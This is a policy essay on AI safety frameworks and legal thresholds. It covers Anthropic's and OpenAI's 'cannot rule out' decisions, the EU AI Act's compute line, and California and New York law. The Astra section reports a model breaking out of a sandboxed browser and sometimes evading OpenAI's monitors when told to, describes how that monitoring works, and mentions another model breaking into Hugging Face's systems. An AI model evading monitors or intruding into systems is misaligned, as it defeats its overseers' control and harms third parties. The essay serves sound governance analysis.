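These frameworks impose a duty when a model crosses any one threshold, whereas some AGI definitions require full marks in every domain. If scores were averaged instead, a model with 95 out of 100 for cyberattack and 5 each for weapons and automated research would score only 35, but it could still shut down a hospital.

Adding dangers to the list therefore makes a trigger more likely, the opposite of the effect of adding requirements to Metaculus's definition of a general AI system. If each of three dangers independently has a 20% chance of appearing within a year, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, while the chance that all three do is 0.8%.

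False alarms add up in the same way. If testers wrongly report each danger 5% of the time, a harmless model has a 14% chance of setting off at least one of three triggers. Each trigger requires its own safeguards, which limits the damage. A company that wrongly suspects its model could help someone make biological weapons will block some legitimate questions about viruses, but it does not have to restrict the model's use in programming.

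Two models that cross capability thresholds may have no dangerous ability in common. This matters little for safety frameworks and laws, because nobody has to treat the two models alike, though it would be a serious fault in a diagnosis.

### When a company cannot rule out a danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not established that the model needed them. A model reaches the relevant threshold if it can give people with basic technical training significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had shown that earlier models were below this threshold but could not show this for Opus 4. The safeguards included tighter security against theft of the model and programs that block dangerous answers about weapons.

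The decision followed from the burden of proof in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the version in force that month, the company could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so a model that might have crossed one did not qualify.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. It had announced in June that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as having reached that threshold, although it had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

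Both companies treated an unresolved result as a reason to act. No particular precaution depends on whether a system is AGI, so an unresolved result on that question calls only for more testing.

The approach becomes harder to sustain as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. "Cannot rule out" is also a vague standard. Taken literally, it would apply to almost any model, since nobody can reduce the probability of a danger to zero. The companies must have some probability in mind that is too small to matter, but their frameworks do not give a figure.

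### Astra and the Critical threshold

The clearest case so far involves Astra, the model that Brockman associated with AGI. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model whenever it used tools.

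According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Software checks the model's internal activity as it produces each token and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If they find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This applies the "cannot rule out" principle to a single alert.

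On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, but some of the answers may have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws while taking it. In sessions led by experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

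Some judgement was still necessary, because OpenAI's definition refers to "many" well-protected systems and these examples involve a few. OpenAI could reasonably infer that a model able to do this to a leading browser could do it to other well-protected systems, but other experts might have wanted more examples.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities, because the model had been found dangerous. Brockman's remark about AGI at the launch had no effect under any contract or safety rule. The two claims also needed different evidence. Working attacks on a browser were relevant to whether Astra was dangerous, regardless of its score for long-term memory.

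The early warning was useful because it gave OpenAI 26 days to strengthen its safeguards before the company confirmed that they were necessary. But the warning did not prompt every precaution OpenAI took that summer. The company paused some training for two weeks after another of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems, an incident that a threshold for Astra could not have prevented.

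OpenAI also had to design its response while the problem was developing. When it published the framework in April 2025, it had not specified safeguards for Critical models, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted at the time. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the framework in mid-August. Some development of Astra continued under tighter controls. Whether OpenAI followed its own instruction to halt depends on when it had specified safeguards that it judged to be adequate.

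OpenAI also judged whether the finished safeguards were good enough, and the framework gave no outsider the power to make that decision. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

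### Learning or retreat

All three companies say they expect their frameworks to change. Some changes correct mistakes. Anthropic's first policy would have required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In 2024 the company decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify those safeguards, and used it as a trigger for further tests instead.

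Anthropic has found automated research especially difficult to define. In February 2026 its threshold referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic chose the rate of progress. If a normal year's improvements are equivalent to using nine times as much computing power in training, doubling the rate means a year's improvements are equivalent to using 81 times as much. Another revision in July excluded the case in which AI does much of the work but the pace of progress stays the same because other sources of improvement have slowed. Anthropic argues that progress would not be accelerating in that case. This reason is coherent, but the revision also makes the threshold harder to cross.

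The biggest dispute is about pausing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite removed that general commitment. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, it may leave the field to careless ones and lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or all its competitors have strong safeguards.

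The argument may be right, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023. A promise to pause regardless of competitors matters most when competitors do not pause, which is the case the new policy excludes. The timing also invites suspicion, since the rewrite came two weeks after Anthropic admitted that it was struggling to rule out that a model had reached its automated-research threshold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its commitment to scaling safely has not changed. That may be true of its intentions, but its promise has changed. The new policy does require more public explanation and outside review, so critics can at least see what the company has decided.

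OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework in 2025 is also disputed. The company argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm (the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and that other policies could deal with it. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the earlier Critical threshold had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model could plausibly cause harm on that scale. Google DeepMind includes manipulation in its framework, though it calls its threshold exploratory.

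A revision to a safety framework can reflect learning or retreat, and one way to tell is whether it changes how the company detects a danger or what the company must do about it. Revisions that improve a test or clarify a definition usually reflect learning. Weakening a duty needs a stronger justification, especially if the company does it just as a model approaches the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, eight days before first applying the standard. It argued that misuse by large numbers of users was a bigger worry than theft by a few employees. This is plausible for biological weapons, but a standard constrains a company only weakly if the company can narrow it just before applying it.

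### The European Union's line and list

A law can prevent a company from rewriting its own duties, but legislators need a threshold they can apply to models they have not seen. The European Union's AI Act therefore starts with training compute. A general-purpose model falls into the stricter "systemic risk" category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations).

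Developers can estimate this number before training, so they know whether the duties are likely to apply. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it. But compute measures the calculations used to train a model, not what the model can do. Better methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of calculations, and a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one.

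The Act deals with this by adding a criteria set. The Commission can designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, using seven criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computing power used in training;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images;
- its results on tests of ability, including how well it learns new tasks and how independently it works;
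- its reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

The annex does not weight its criteria or set a minimum number that a model must meet. This is acceptable because the Commission has the authority to decide, but it would be a fault in a definition meant for public use. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can also argue that the model does not present systemic risks. The threshold is a simple way to classify most models, and the criteria let officials deal with those it misclassifies.

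Developers of models in this category must test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties apply whether or not a model is an AGI, although the criterion about learning new tasks independently is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a compute threshold, but one ten times higher. Its main duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. The final version of New York's RAISE Act follows the same model and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

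| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue, for the main duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Time limit for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
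| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Oversight | Reports go to the state's emergency services office | A new office in the state's financial regulator |

The main duties apply only to developers with both high compute and high revenue. This exempts small firms and universities, but it also exempts a low-revenue company with a dangerous model. The European list could cover such a company because it has no revenue requirement.

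California law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve at least one of several specified dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the law covers some risks that the company's voluntary framework does not. OpenAI covers its legal duties in California and Europe in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Anthropic also handles legal requirements separately.

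SB 53 requires each large developer to describe its own thresholds for how capable a model must be before stronger safeguards apply, rather than setting them in the law. A developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its published framework. This makes voluntary promises partly enforceable, but also gives companies a reason to make vague promises.

An early dispute shows how much a threshold's wording can matter. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports a watchdog's accusation that OpenAI broke its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI treated this coding model as High for cyberattack. For models at that level, its framework lists safeguards against misalignment when they are used at large scale inside the company. But the same part of the framework says the danger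 arises "in conjunction with" an ability to work alone for long periods. The watchdog treated the High rating as enough to require the safeguards, while OpenAI argued that they were necessary only if a model had both abilities.

### How likely a danger must be

Companies and governments will sometimes act against a danger that turns out not to exist, and sometimes miss a real one. If they can estimate how much harm each error would do, they can work out how likely a danger has to be before they act.

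Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *C*_f the cost of a false alarm and *C*_m the cost of a miss. Acting causes an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*_f, because the action is a mistake only if the model is safe. Waiting causes an expected loss of *pC*_m. Acting is therefore better when

*p* > *C*_f / (*C*_f + *C*_m)

Suppose safeguards cost $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion in damage if the model is dangerous. A false alarm wastes $1 billion, and a miss costs $9 billion, which is the damage minus the money saved on safeguards. The company should therefore act if the probability of danger is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. At 20%, the expected loss is $1.8 billion from waiting and $0.8 billion from acting. At 5%, it is $0.45 billion from waiting and $0.95 billion from acting.

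This explains why a company can be right to act on a test result that is probably wrong. If 5% of new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones, then out of 1,000 models it would flag 45 dangerous ones and 190 safe ones. A flagged model would have only a 19% chance of being dangerous, but that is still above 10%. A model that passed would have a less than 1% chance of being dangerous, so the company could go ahead.

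The rule also supports using several thresholds for the same danger. Extra monitoring costs much less than halting development, so it is worth starting at a lower probability of danger. If halting cost as much as a miss, that probability would have to exceed 50%. A less effective safeguard also raises the threshold. If the $1 billion safeguards prevented only half of the $10 billion in damage, a miss would cost a net $4 billion and the threshold would rise to 20%.

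The figures for a real model would be rough guesses, and nobody can reliably estimate the cost of a pandemic. A company would also count all of its own lost sales but bear only part of the cost of a disaster, so it would prefer a higher threshold than the public would. This difference is the best argument for having someone outside the company set the threshold. Publishing the estimated probability and assumed costs would make a "cannot rule out" judgment much easier to check.

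### Choosing a form for each job

A single number with a low cut-off suits early warning. Training compute is useful because it is available before a model exists, and developers can then run an automated test with an alert threshold during development. Neither measures danger well, but a false alarm at this stage leads only to a closer examination.

Binding duties need a list of dangers, any one of which is enough to trigger them, and the safeguards for each danger need to be written down before a model reaches the threshold. Averaging across abilities could hide a dangerous one, and requiring every ability would delay the duties until the last one developed. Laws can use compute and revenue to determine which companies must carry out the assessments, since lawyers can check both without testing a model. Someone outside the company should be able to challenge the result, but none of the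 three voluntary frameworks guarantees this in every case.

For public communication, a cognitive profile with a separate statement about each danger would be more useful than a verdict on AGI. "Welcome to the AGI era" left out three things that users of Astra needed to know: the model could break into well-protected systems, OpenAI had restricted this ability, and the model sometimes evaded monitoring when testers told it to.
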